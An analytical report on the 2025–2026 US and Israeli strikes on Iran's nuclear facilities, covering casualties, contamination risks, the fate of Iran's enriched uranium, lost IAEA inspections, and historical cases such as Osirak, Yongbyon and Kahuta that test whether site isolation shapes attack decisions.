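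After the American bombing, Grossi said in the IAEA's *Update on Developments in Iran (4)* (2025), published on 22 June, that he expected no health consequences outside the three bombed sites. Two days later, the IAEA's *Update on Developments in Iran (6)* (2025) described two holes above the underground halls at Natanz. It warned of local contamination beneath them but assured neighbouring countries that their people were safe.

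Most of the readings near the plants came from Iran's regulator, because the IAEA had stopped its inspections during the fighting. Iran had little reason to hide a leak that it could have blamed on its enemies, though it might have wanted to prevent panic. The IAEA's *Update on Developments in Iran (7)* (2025) also reports normal radiation levels in the Gulf, based on a 48-country monitoring network. That network would have detected a major release from a damaged power reactor, but it could not have detected a small chemical leak beside a plant.

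The outcome was much closer to what experts said in June 2025 than to the 2012 forecasts. The 2012 study may still have been right about the chemistry. It said casualties would fall if Iran moved its hexafluoride away from Isfahan, and Israel's attacks appear to have missed the nuclear material there. If the same bombs had hit a full store of the gas while the wind was blowing towards the city, the result might have been very different.

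### Few deaths at the plants, many in the war

As far as is known, the American strikes killed nobody. At Fordow, this was due at least as much to warning as to location. Nine days of war had given Iran good reason to evacuate the plant, and it appears to have done so before the bombers came (Newsio 2025). The 2012 study had assumed that an attack would kill or injure almost everyone on site, or between 3,500 and 5,500 people at the four facilities it examined. Israel's surprise attack on Al Kibar killed at least ten workers, although the site was in the middle of a desert.

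By 25 June, Iran's health ministry had counted 627 dead and 4,870 injured in the war as a whole, according to Defense Mirror's *627 Iranians Killed, 4,870 Injured in Israeli, U.S. Strikes* (2025). Most of the casualties were in Tehran and Kermanshah provinces, which contain neither enrichment plant.

Human Rights Activists in Iran, a group based in the United States, counted a higher total of 1,190 dead by 28 June, according to Wikipedia's *Casualties of the Twelve-Day War*. The total included 436 civilians, 435 military personnel and 319 people whose status the group could not confirm. On these numbers, civilians made up between 37% and 63% of the dead, depending on how many of the unconfirmed cases were civilians. Iran's missiles killed 28 civilians and an off-duty soldier in Israel.

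Israel killed so many people because it attacked much more than the enrichment plants. It killed at least ten nuclear scientists and seventeen senior security officials, and it bombed missile bases, fuel depots, a prison and the state broadcaster. Some of its targets outside the plants belonged to the nuclear programme, including workshops in Tehran and the nearby city of Karaj where Iran made and tested centrifuge parts. Several of the dead scientists taught at a university. The people who understand the technology mostly live in cities, even when a government builds its main plant somewhere remote.

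Israel attacked other targets to weaken Iran's ability to fight back. A state that bombs a country with a large missile force has good reason to attack the launchers and commanders at the same time. Israel could bomb a single building in Iraq in 1981 because Iraq was busy with another war, and in Syria in 2007 because it expected Assad to keep quiet. Against Iran, Israel planned a war from the start, so an estimate of the deaths at Natanz or Fordow alone would have been a poor guide to how many people its ministers' decision would kill.

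### Why the attackers left Bushehr alone

Israel and the United States did not attack Iran's only nuclear power plant in June 2025, although it had no mountain above it and would have been easy to hit. The plant stands on the Gulf coast, less than seven miles from Bushehr, a city of about 240,000 people.

Grossi told the Security Council that a direct hit on the Bushehr nuclear power plant, which held thousands of kilograms of nuclear material, could release a very large amount of radioactivity. Bombing the only two power lines that supplied the plant could do the same by causing the core to melt. In the worst case, governments might have to evacuate people, keep them indoors or give them iodine tablets at distances of up to several hundred kilometres.

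People in the region were already frightened. On 19 June an Israeli military spokesman mistakenly said that Israel had struck Bushehr, a statement Israel soon withdrew. According to CSIS, Oman told its citizens what to do in a nuclear emergency and Bahrain prepared 33 shelters. The Gulf states were particularly worried about their drinking water, because much of it comes from seawater that radioactive material could contaminate. Several also host American forces, so an accident at Bushehr would have harmed American partners.

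Besides fearing contamination, the attackers may have left Bushehr alone because it mattered much less to a weapons programme than the enrichment plants did. It burns low-enriched Russian fuel, Iran has to send the used fuel back to Russia, and Iran is not thought able to separate plutonium on a large scale. CSIS expects attackers to avoid sites like this, where the danger is high and the military value is low. Since both reasons favoured sparing Bushehr, we can't tell from this case alone which counted for more.

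On 19 June Israel bombed Iran's unfinished heavy-water reactor at Arak, a type well suited to making plutonium. It contained no nuclear material. Bombing a running reactor there would have seriously endangered Khondab, a town of about 72,000 people two miles away. In Tehran, Israel hit a building where Iran made centrifuge rotors but left the working research reactor alone. The attackers bombed the empty reactor and avoided the two that contained fuel. This gives a little support to the account Israel gave of its own reasoning in 1981, although the research reactor's small size and limited military value may also explain why Israel spared it.

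The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026. Bushehr was still running that November, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). IAEA inspectors had visited it from 12 to 15 September, and it was the only Iranian nuclear facility they had been able to inspect since June 2025.

### What leaders said about civilians

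American officials presented the small number of people at risk as a sign that their aims were limited. At the Pentagon on 22 June, Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, said the operation "did not target Iranian troops or the Iranian people". He added that it was intentionally narrow and was not about regime change. These remarks were meant for Tehran as much as for the American public, since Hegseth also said that Washington was privately urging Iran to negotiate.

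Trump made the message less clear that same day by writing that he would expect regime change if Iran's leaders could not make the country great again. He had already threatened to attack other targets if peace did not come quickly.

Neither man claimed that the United States had attacked because few people would die. Hegseth cited the threat from Iran's programme and Iran's refusal to give up enrichment in talks. CSIS concludes that fear of contamination affected which sites Israel chose, and how and when it struck them, but was not the main influence on its strategy. That seems right, but CSIS inferred it from the pattern of targets, without access to the planners' deliberations. Nothing comparable to Ambassador Lewis's 1981 cable has yet come out.

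The war as a whole was harder to describe as considerate of civilians. The Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* reports that Iran and Israel each accused the other of deliberately hitting residential areas. Grossi took a different position from all the governments involved, repeating throughout the fighting that nobody should ever attack a nuclear facility, including those where he had found no danger to the public.

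### Iran's missiles at Al Udeid

Iran retaliated against the United States on 23 June by firing ballistic missiles at Al Udeid Air Base in Qatar, where thousands of American personnel had been stationed. The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Report* (2025) calls the attack "largely symbolic" and reports no casualties or damage. Trump called it "weak". The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Strikes on Nuclear Sites in Iran* (2025) records that he also thanked Iran for giving early notice, which he said had made it possible for nobody to be hurt. Hours later he announced the ceasefire, which Qatar had helped arrange.

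There were no American casualties because Iran gave advance notice of its retaliation. Giving notice was part of Iran's restraint, so it doesn't explain why Iran was restrained. Iran's leaders had evidently decided to be seen to retaliate without killing any Americans. There are two plausible explanations for that decision.

One explanation for Iran's limited response to the American strikes is that they apparently killed no one. Iran fired waves of missiles at Israeli cities after Israel killed generals, scientists and hundreds of other people. When the United States damaged three nuclear sites within the same two weeks, Iran fired only one salvo, with a warning. Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, could then claim victory and say that the attacks on the nuclear sites had not achieved "anything significant". That would have been much harder to say after a strike that killed thousands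 of people in Qom.

The other explanation is that Iran was weak and afraid of a larger war. The Congressional Research Service's *Israel-Iran Conflict, U.S. Strikes, and Ceasefire* (2025) cites reports that Israel may have destroyed a significant part of Iran's missile launchers. Israel had also killed many of the commanders who would have run a long campaign. Trump had promised to answer any retaliation with far greater force than he had just used. Elliott Abrams, a former White House official who took part in the debate over Al Kibar, predicted that if American soldiers were killed, the American reaction would be "fierce" and would threaten the regime's survival.

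Fear of the consequences explains Iran's restraint against American bases more than a shortage of missiles does. Iran was still firing at Israel after the attack on Al Udeid, and Qatar is close enough for shorter-range missiles that could never have reached Israel, so Iran could probably have done more damage to the bases.

The effect of the low death toll is harder to separate from that fear, because the United States killed nobody and was also the attacker Iran had most reason to fear. Iran would probably have been cautious towards the United States even if some workers had died at Fordow. A massacre in a holy city, however, might have forced Iran's leaders into a response they knew to be dangerous. The June war gives some support to the idea that a strike with few deaths brings a mild reply, but only where the attacker is much stronger and the victim is already losing.

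## Did the 2025 strikes set back Iran's nuclear programme?

The strikes of June 2025 wrecked the plants where Iran enriched uranium, but most of its uranium enriched to 60% probably survived. Israel killed some of Iran's nuclear scientists, but many people who know how to build a centrifuge remain. Foreign governments know much less about the programme than they did before the bombing, because Iran has kept inspectors out of the damaged sites.

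Iran might need years to replace its enrichment plants, but far less time to make a single bomb from the uranium it has left. Any estimate of the delay therefore depends on what Iran is trying to do.

### The enrichment plants

The evidence of loss is strongest for the plants. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that the strikes knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025) quotes the institute's conclusion that the attacks left "no identifiable route" to weapon-grade uranium at those plants. The figure is an inference, because the institute relied on IAEA reports and no inspector had entered the centrifuge halls since the bombing.

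Iranian officials have said the country stopped enriching uranium because of the damage at Natanz and Fordow, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. They might have said this anyway to discourage another attack, but the claim fits the physical evidence.

The attacks also damaged four facilities at Isfahan where Iran converted uranium from one chemical form to another and made reactor fuel. Centrifuges process uranium as a gas, but bombs use uranium metal, so Iran would need conversion equipment as well as centrifuges to make a weapon.

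Nobody outside Iran knows how many centrifuges it had in storage. Since February 2021, Iran has kept inspectors out of the workshops where it makes and tests them. A few hundred spare machines would be a tiny fraction of what Iran lost, but they could be enough to finish enriching the uranium that was already at 60%.

### Why 60% uranium needs so little further work

The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% when Israel attacked on 13 June 2025. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it. Iran also had about six tonnes enriched up to 5%, but turning that into bomb material would take much more work.

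Murphy reports that Iran's 60% enriched uranium would be enough for ten nuclear weapons by an IAEA yardstick, if Iran enriched it further. The yardstick is 25 kg of uranium-235 per weapon, and Iran's stock contained about 265 kg. It may be enough for more than ten, since Albright assumed that an early Iraqi bomb would have needed only about 15 kg of weapon-grade uranium.

Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units. The standard formula gives the following figures for making 1 kg of 90% uranium in two steps:

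| Step | Separative work units |
|---|---|
| Natural uranium to 1.75 kg of 60% uranium | about 219 |
| 1.75 kg of 60% uranium to 1 kg of 90% uranium | about 2 |

These figures assume that the leftover uranium contains 0.3% uranium-235 after the first step and 20% after the second. Other assumptions change the totals, but the first step, which removes nearly all of the uranium-238, always accounts for almost all of the work (about 99% in this case).

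If a plant needed a year to make one bomb's worth of material from natural uranium, it could in principle make the same amount from uranium enriched to 60% in about four days. Preparing the centrifuges would take longer, but a small plant would be enough. Destroying 22,000 centrifuges therefore did much more to prevent Iran from building a large arsenal than from making a first bomb.

The strikes did stop the stock from growing. In November 2024, in retaliation for a critical IAEA resolution, Iran had announced that it would quadruple its monthly output of 60% uranium. If it had kept enriching until December 2026, it would now have a much larger stock.

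### What happened to the stock?

When the attacks began, Iran notified the IAEA of unspecified "special measures" to protect its uranium and machinery, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*. Iran said it would explain them later. More than a year later, the IAEA still could not say how much enriched uranium Iran had or where it was.

Outsiders have therefore had to estimate how much of the uranium enriched to 60% survived and where it is. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* reports that in February 2026 the IAEA and Western powers believed most of it was intact. According to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026), the Institute for Science and International Security thinks that 265 to 287 kg may be buried at Isfahan and up to 80 kg at Fordow,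 with the rest at Natanz. The article notes that nobody has independently confirmed the Fordow figure. If the Isfahan figure is right, that site alone has enough for six weapons by the IAEA's measure.

Most of the material is in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks, so Iran could move it without large vehicles. American intelligence agencies reportedly believe that Iranians can still reach the stock at Isfahan through a narrow opening.

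They are also watching the site constantly, and President Trump has threatened to bomb any place where Iran resumes nuclear work. "We follow the material, that's where the action is," he said in July 2026. Iran could probably dig out its uranium, but it would risk being seen and attacked before it finished a weapon. For now, surveillance and the threat of another attack may be delaying Iran more than the rubble is.

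### The uninspected plant at Isfahan

Iran would need somewhere to enrich the uranium after recovering it. On 12 June 2025, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan to the IAEA. Inspectors had planned to visit on 13 June but had to cancel when Israel attacked that day, and they still have not seen the plant.

The IAEA does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it has ever contained nuclear material. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), diplomats believe it is in the tunnel network that the attackers bombed. Iran told the agency in February 2026 that the plant had been "subjected to illegal military attacks" but did not describe its condition.

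That month the agency also disclosed that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic near the tunnel entrance. It mentioned the traffic again in a report of 13 November. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) presumes that the agency is worried about Iran moving some of its enriched uranium towards the new plant.

If the plant survived with centrifuges in it, one tunnel complex would hold both the uranium and the means to finish enriching it. But the plant may have been an empty hall when the war began, or the bombs may have ruined it, and the vehicles may have belonged to crews repairing or guarding the tunnels.

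### Pickaxe Mountain

The deep tunnels near Natanz, at a site Americans call Pickaxe Mountain, showed no damage after the June strikes. Iran started digging there in 2020, after a fire destroyed a building at Natanz where it assembled advanced centrifuges. Iran blamed sabotage and said the underground halls would replace the building.

*What Is Pickaxe Mountain, Iran's Underground Nuclear Site That Trump Is Threatening?* (Sutherland and Cleary, 2026) quotes James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who thinks the facility is very likely at least 100 metres deep. "There's just no way to destroy this facility," he said. An attacker could at best try to collapse the entrances.

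By late July 2026 construction was continuing, and the Institute for Science and International Security judged that the site was not yet operating. Its *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* had named the mountain as a candidate for rebuilding every stage of the centrifuge programme, from making parts to enriching uranium. The institute has also pointed out that an assembly hall is of little use without parts, and the strikes destroyed Iran's ability to make them.

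Trump threatened several times in July to bomb the mountain, although he said the United States saw no activity there. Iran's foreign ministry says no nuclear work is taking place at the site, but inspectors have never been inside.

### What Iran's engineers still know

Bombs can destroy machines far more easily than they can destroy expertise. Iran had designed, built and run centrifuges for years before the strikes, and many people had taken part. The IAEA and Western governments also say Iran had an organised nuclear weapons programme until 2003, so some of its scientists have probably worked on weapon design.

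The deaths of at least ten nuclear scientists in June 2025 may have deprived Iran of experience that it cannot easily replace, especially in work that only a few people understood. No public source gives a convincing estimate of how long this has delayed the programme.

In December 2026 Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said that Iran had the expertise to rebuild the damaged sites, according to Press TV's *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026). Press TV is a state broadcaster, and Eslami would be very unlikely to admit it if the killings had crippled his organisation. But his claim is plausible for centrifuges, because Iran made thousands of them itself. Unlike Syria, which depended on North Korea for its reactor, Iran would not need a foreign partner to start again.

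### The loss of inspections

Until Israel attacked, IAEA inspectors had access to all of Iran's declared nuclear sites, including its enrichment plants. They stopped work when the bombing began, and on 2 July 2025 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

At first, Iran still cooperated in part. Inspectors returned to the Bushehr power plant in August, and in September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspecting every declared site. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) records that by late February 2026 inspectors had visited every declared facility that had not been bombed, except one in the early stages of construction. But Iran did not let them into any of the bombed facilities. It cancelled the Cairo agreement on 20 November 2025, the same day the IAEA's board demanded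 a full account of Iran's uranium.

The attacks of 28 February 2026 stopped inspections again. Since then inspectors have visited only Bushehr, which Iran keeps open at Russia's insistence, according to the FDD (2026), a Washington think tank. In June, after a preliminary peace agreement, Grossi expected inspections to go ahead elsewhere, but Iran did not admit his inspectors to the bombed sites. On 9 September the agency's board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council.

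Iran told the IAEA in November that talks on monitoring could not proceed while Trump was threatening to attack its nuclear facilities. Later that month Eslami ruled out inspections under threat as long as the agency refused to condemn the strikes, according to Press TV's *Iran's nuclear chief* (2026). The agency maintains that Iran's treaty obligations do not depend on whether the country feels safe.

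Iran has some reason to fear that inspectors' findings could help an attacker. The Associated Press reports that Iran complained to the IAEA about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme. But secrecy would also help Iran if it were recovering its uranium, so this secrecy is consistent with both fear of attack and an attempt to build a bomb.

Under its guidelines, the IAEA should verify highly enriched uranium every month, but by December 2026 it had not checked Iran's stock for about a year and a half. Inspectors may never be able to account for all of it. If they return and find less than the full 440.9 kg, they will have to decide whether the rest is under rubble or in a hidden plant.

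Iran was already restricting inspectors before the strikes. In 2021 it stopped applying an agreement that had let them visit undeclared sites, so the strikes did not cause all of the current gaps in what is known about its nuclear programme. But they led to the loss of regular checks on Iran's 60% enriched uranium, which were the outside world's best warning of a rush to build a bomb.

### Obliteration, months or years

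Trump said the American strikes had "completely and totally obliterated" their targets. Within days, journalists obtained a preliminary assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, that the strikes had delayed the programme by only a few months. Senior officials then gave much longer estimates.

| Source of estimate | Stated effect | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
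| President Trump, 21 June 2025 | Sites "obliterated" | Physical damage, with no date for recovery |
| Defense Intelligence Agency, leaked 24 June | A few months | Time for Iran to resume, if much of its equipment and uranium had survived |
| John Ratcliffe, CIA director, 25 June | Years | Time to rebuild several destroyed facilities |
| Sean Parnell, Pentagon spokesman, 2 July | One to two years | Setback to the programme as a whole, with no stated goal |

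Much of the disagreement comes from people measuring different things. Ratcliffe could be right that Iran would need years to rebuild Natanz and Fordow, even if it could start a small plant within months. At the end of June 2025, Grossi thought Iran could have a few groups of centrifuges running again within months.

The estimates also rest on different assumptions about the damage. The leaked assessment was reportedly that many of the centrifuges were intact, which looks wrong given the later estimate that nearly 22,000 were lost. But the assessment was probably right that the strikes had not eliminated the enriched uranium.

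Trump's word accurately describes some of the buildings but not the programme. In October 2026, nearly sixteen months after the strikes, Vice President JD Vance was still demanding that Iran make a "meaningful" cut in its capacity to enrich uranium.

None of these public estimates compared what Iran could do after the strikes with what it would have done without them. If Iran had decided in June 2025 to make weapon-grade uranium as fast as possible, it could have had enough for a bomb within weeks. As far as anyone outside Iran knows, it still had not made any weapon-grade uranium by December 2026. On this assumption, the delay is already about a year and a half, although the later attacks and threats account for part of it.

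If Iran instead meant to stay at 60% enrichment indefinitely and use its stockpile as a bargaining chip, the strikes delayed a bomb that it was not building. If they also persuaded its leaders to build one, they brought the bomb closer.

### The war that began on 28 February 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again eight months after the June strikes. In the months between, the IAEA saw activity at Natanz and Fordow in satellite images but could not tell what it was for. An image from January 2026 shows a new roof over a destroyed building at Natanz. No evidence emerged that Iran had resumed enrichment, but eight months was too short to test a prediction that the strikes would set the programme back two years. Iran may also have been able to resume enrichment but held off to avoid another attack.

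The second war did less damage to the known nuclear sites than the first. By 3 March the attackers had hit the entrance buildings of the main plant at Natanz. Later that month Iran reported an attack on a factory that made heavy water for its unfinished reactor near Arak, and satellite images showed severe damage. Iran also reported four attacks on the Bushehr power plant site, which the attackers had not hit in 2025. The IAEA confirmed damage to a structure about 350 metres from the reactor.

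In early June the IAEA's reports to its board showed very little change since February, according to The Algemeiner's *First IAEA Report on Iran’s Nuclear Program Since February Shows Little Change*, partly because the agency could not visit the sites. But the largest enrichment plants were already out of action and the remaining uranium was underground, so the bombers had less to gain.

On 17 June 2026 Trump signed a preliminary agreement that called for Iran to dilute its highly enriched uranium, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). Mixing the uranium with less enriched material would undo much of the enrichment. Fighting resumed on 7 July, largely over the Strait of Hormuz, and there is no sign that Iran diluted the uranium.

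By November the two governments were exchanging messages about new talks. Iran ruled out sending its uranium abroad, and Trump said the United States did not need a deal. He defended the bombing and said he would "do it again because long term, it's the only answer".

If Trump is right, the delay will last only as long as the United States keeps renewing the threat and is willing to carry it out. That now has serious drawbacks. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz after the February attack, and Vance blamed the war for the Republicans' losses in the midterm elections.

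### Has Iran's motive grown?

Before the strikes, the IAEA had no credible indication that Iran was running a coordinated weapons programme. Its report of 31 May 2025 found that Iran had broken its obligations by hiding past nuclear work at several locations, but the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* stresses that the agency found no evidence of a current secret programme. Israel and the United States argued that Iran was getting too close to being able to produce a weapon.

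Both positions fit the known facts. Iran's research reactor in Tehran uses uranium enriched to 20% and its power plant at Bushehr uses uranium enriched to 4.5%, so neither needed uranium enriched to 60%. Iran's leaders seem to have wanted to be close to having a bomb, for bargaining or for safety, without visibly deciding to build one.

The attacks gave Iran's leaders reasons to reconsider stopping short of a bomb. Iran had kept its enrichment just below weapon grade, and that restraint had not protected it. On 26 February 2026 Iranian and American negotiators met for indirect talks in Geneva, with technical discussions due to follow in Vienna the next week. Two days later the United States and Israel attacked and killed Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader. After that, Iranian officials would have found it much harder to argue that negotiating was safer than building a bomb.

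By September, Al-Monitor's *Could Iran's nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) suggested that Iran's case for building a weapon might be getting stronger. This is an inference from Iran's situation, and there is no public evidence of an order to build one. Iran still says that it does not want nuclear weapons and will resume full cooperation with inspectors when conditions allow, but it would probably say the same if it had secretly changed its mind. Its agreement in June to dilute the uranium is better evidence of restraint, because dilution would have removed its quickest route to a bomb.

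Even with a stronger motive, Iran would find it hard to build a weapon. It has lost its known working enrichment plants, and it would have to recover the uranium, enrich it and build the weapon while American and Israeli intelligence watched for each step. Iraq also became more determined after 1981, but it could work for years without anyone bombing its new sites. Iran's leaders have to assume that a plant would be attacked if it were discovered.

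The physical losses have probably mattered more so far, because they make any attempt slower and more dangerous. That could change if Iran's leaders became willing to take the risk, since they would need only a small hidden plant and part of the surviving stock. The lack of evidence for such a plant is only mildly reassuring while inspectors are shut out. In June 1983, the CIA could not identify a weapons programme in Iraq, although Iraq had opened a secret enrichment office about 18 months earlier, roughly the time between the strikes on Iran and December 2026.

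## Does isolation explain which nuclear sites were attacked?

Osirak, Al Kibar, Natanz and Fordow all stood outside cities, and all four were bombed. But they are on the list only because they were bombed, so they don't show that isolation makes an attack more likely. We also need to know how many remote sites were never bombed.

A list of bombed nuclear sites can't by itself show whether isolation mattered, because that also depends on how many of the sites governments considered bombing were remote. Suppose governments seriously considered bombing 20 sites, and bombed four remote ones and one near a city. If 16 of the 20 were remote, they bombed a quarter of the remote sites and a quarter of the others, so isolation made no difference. If only eight were remote, they bombed half of the remote sites and one in twelve of the others, which would be strong evidence that isolation matters.

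Selection bias is a serious problem here because governments usually keep large reactors away from big cities for safety, and secret plants away from witnesses. Most targets would therefore be fairly remote even if attackers paid no attention to location.

Including attacks that leaders considered and dropped only partly solves the problem. Fear of civilian deaths would have deterred attacks most at sites so close to a city that no official ever proposed bombing them, and those sites have no dropped plans for historians to find.

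### Attacks near cities

The link between isolation and attack weakens when more attacks are included. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, which predates the 2025 strikes, counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear facilities or materials in states without nuclear weapons. Several of the targets were close to large populations. The Tuwaitha centre near Baghdad, where Osirak stood, was attacked by Iran in 1980, Israel in 1981 and the United States in 1991. In January 1993 the US Navy fired cruise missiles at an enrichment plant at Zaafaraniyah, on the edge of Baghdad, to punish Iraq for obstructing inspectors.

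Iraq first bombed Iran's Bushehr power plant in March 1984, while it was under construction, and attacked it several more times during the Iran–Iraq War, including a November 1987 raid that Tehran said killed ten people. Israel and the United States spared the plant in June 2025, when it was as close to the city as before but its reactor was running. The attackers also had different aims, since Iraq was bombing economic targets in general, while Israel and the United States wanted to stop work on weapons. Even so, the risk of contamination from a running reactor explains the change better than the plant's distance from the city does.

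### China and Kahuta

In the early 1960s President John F. Kennedy feared that China would soon have a nuclear weapon. According to Fuhrmann, the options put to Kennedy included hitting Chinese nuclear facilities with tactical nuclear weapons and sending in saboteurs from Taiwan. The United States did neither, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

The United States considered attacking China's nuclear sites but did not, although several of the main ones were in the thinly populated north-west and more isolated than Osirak. Fuhrmann attributes this restraint partly to fear of the military consequences. Deaths near the sites were probably not the main obstacle, since officials were prepared to discuss using nuclear weapons, though that does not show they would have ordered their use. The Soviet Union also considered bombing China's nuclear facilities, during a border crisis in 1969,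 but did not. By then China could have retaliated with nuclear weapons.

Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta was only about 30 km from Islamabad. India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, considered a joint operation with Israel to destroy it in 1982 and 1984, as did her son and successor, Rajiv Gandhi, in 1986–87. Fuhrmann reports that Indira Gandhi approved a plan, but that India called off the raid at the last minute.

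One reason India did not attack Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta was the fear that "the international community would condemn us". India also had its own nuclear sites to protect, and Pakistani officials considered attacking them in 1984. India's main nuclear research centre was at Trombay, in Mumbai, where a damaged reactor could have endangered millions of people. The hazard at Kahuta was mainly chemical, so an Indian planner may have had more reason to worry about deaths in Mumbai than around Kahuta. In 1988 the two governments agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations.

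Fuhrmann lists other plans that were never carried out. Egypt planned to destroy Israel's Dimona reactor, in the Negev desert, during the crisis of 1967. In the 1970s the Soviet Union asked the United States to help it attack South Africa's enrichment plant near Pretoria, but Washington did not take up the idea. Nearby populations might help explain the restraint at Kahuta and in South Africa, but they cannot explain the restraint in the Negev or in north-western China.

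### Yongbyon, 1994

North Korea's nuclear complex at Yongbyon is the most useful of these cases because the officials who planned an attack on it later explained why they held back. The Cato Institute places the complex 60 miles north of Pyongyang, several times as far from the capital as Osirak was from Baghdad. In the spring of 1994, North Korea was preparing to remove fuel rods from the reactor and extract enough plutonium for five or six bombs. William Perry, the US defense secretary, had a plan drawn up to destroy the complex with cruise missiles and F-117 stealth aircraft, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Former Defense Secretary William Perry on why we didn’t go to war* (2017).

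Ashton Carter, an assistant secretary of defense when the strike was planned, described the planners' expectations in Harvard Magazine's *The Korean Nuclear Crisis* (2003). They were confident that a strike would collapse the reactor on top of the plutonium and set the programme back many years. They also believed they could hit the reactor while it was running without sending a radioactive plume downwind. They may have been too confident, but their beliefs still matter most for explaining the decision. By their estimate, the strike itself would have killed few people outside the complex.

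They worried about Seoul, whose suburbs begin a few miles from the border. Carter thought North Korea might respond with artillery and missile fire on the city and perhaps an invasion, and that the resulting war could cause hundreds of thousands of casualties. Perry said in Frontline's *William Perry* (2003) that the strike could be surgical and that "the only problem" was that it would quite likely start a war. Reiter quotes a similar warning from the American general Gary Luck that if the United States carried out another strike like Osirak, the North Koreans "will be coming south".

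Carter and Perry were speaking years later and defending a policy they had helped to make, but there is also evidence from the time. In April 1994 South Korea's defence minister, Rhee Byong Tae, told Perry that another war would leave his country "totally wiped out", according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2014).

A planner who cares about all the casualties that an attack might cause has to add those from retaliation:

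Expected casualties = casualties at the site + (chance of retaliation × casualties from retaliation)

Suppose, for illustration, that bombing a remote site would cause 100 casualties and bombing the same plant near a city would cause 5,000. A 50% chance of retaliation that causes 200,000 casualties adds 100,000 expected casualties in both cases. The totals become 100,100 and 105,000, so isolation reduces expected casualties by less than 5%. Against a weaker state, with a 10% chance of retaliation that causes 1,000 casualties, the totals are 200 and 5,100, so isolation reduces them by about 96%. Isolation should therefore matter most when the victim is unable or unwilling to retaliate.

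The formula counts every casualty equally, but governments care about some deaths more than others. Israeli ministers left little record of concern for Iraqi deaths in 1981. Perry said in 2017 that Americans had to care about South Koreans as much as about their own citizens, because South Korea was an ally. He was speaking a week after American missiles hit a Syrian air base, a strike he considered "relatively cost-free" for the United States.

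There were reasons for restraint besides fear for Seoul. In The Wilson Quarterly's *North Korea's Nuclear 'Threat'*, Mazarr argues that a surgical strike would not have worked, because North Korea had dug shelters deep into hard rock. It may also have already separated some plutonium, little enough to fit inside a football, and American officials did not know where it was. Carter agreed that North Korea might have had one or two bombs' worth hidden, but he thought the strike was worth planning because the fuel rods at Yongbyon held far more.

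Perry never rejected the plan, but set it aside while the administration pursued sanctions and prepared to reinforce its troops in South Korea, even though North Korea had said it would treat sanctions as an act of war. Officials were briefing President Clinton on the reinforcements when former president Jimmy Carter telephoned from North Korea to say that its leader, Kim Il Sung, was ready to stop the programme in exchange for a different type of reactor. We therefore do not know whether the United States would have bombed Yongbyon if diplomacy had failed.

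The Syrian reactor at Al Kibar was modelled on North Korea's at Yongbyon, and both were far from large cities. As defense secretary in the early 1990s, Dick Cheney rejected the use of force against North Korea, according to the National Security Archive (2017), but as vice president in 2007 he wanted the United States to bomb Al Kibar. Isolation cannot explain why his position differed. Syria's weaker ability to retaliate might, though his views on the use of force may also have changed after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

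### The statistical evidence

Each case has many possible explanations, so it helps to look for patterns across all of them. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. They counted a plan as serious if a leader or cabinet-level official authorised it, argued for it in private, or asked another country to help carry it out. They tested which conditions made such cases more likely.

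They found that states were more likely to attack or consider attacking if they had fought the other country before, if that country's government was highly autocratic, and if the two had divergent foreign policy interests. According to FORRT's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fox and colleagues reran the analysis in 2020 with the original data and code and got the same estimate for the effect of past violent conflict. This shows that the calculation is correct but does not test whether the list of episodes is complete.

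Fuhrmann and Kreps do not report effects for a site's distance from civilians or the expected number of deaths. The three factors they emphasise describe a government or its relations with a rival, so they would be the same for a suburban reactor and a desert reactor in the same country. Their findings show which countries' programmes are in danger, but not whether moving a plant would change the risk.

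Fuhrmann and Kreps conclude that the prospect of military retaliation does not deter states from attacking nuclear programmes, and that international condemnation does not appear to either. This seems to contradict the evidence from Yongbyon, but the outcome they study includes attacks that leaders considered and then dropped. Yongbyon therefore counts as a case in which the United States was willing to consider force. Measuring the outcome this way would make it hard to detect a fear that stops leaders only at the last step.

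Fuhrmann gives more weight to such fears in his own survey of the cases. He writes that the United States held back from bombing China and North Korea partly because it feared the military consequences, and that India held back from bombing Kahuta partly because it expected condemnation. The two findings are compatible if threat determines which attacks leaders consider, and the expected consequences help determine which ones they order.

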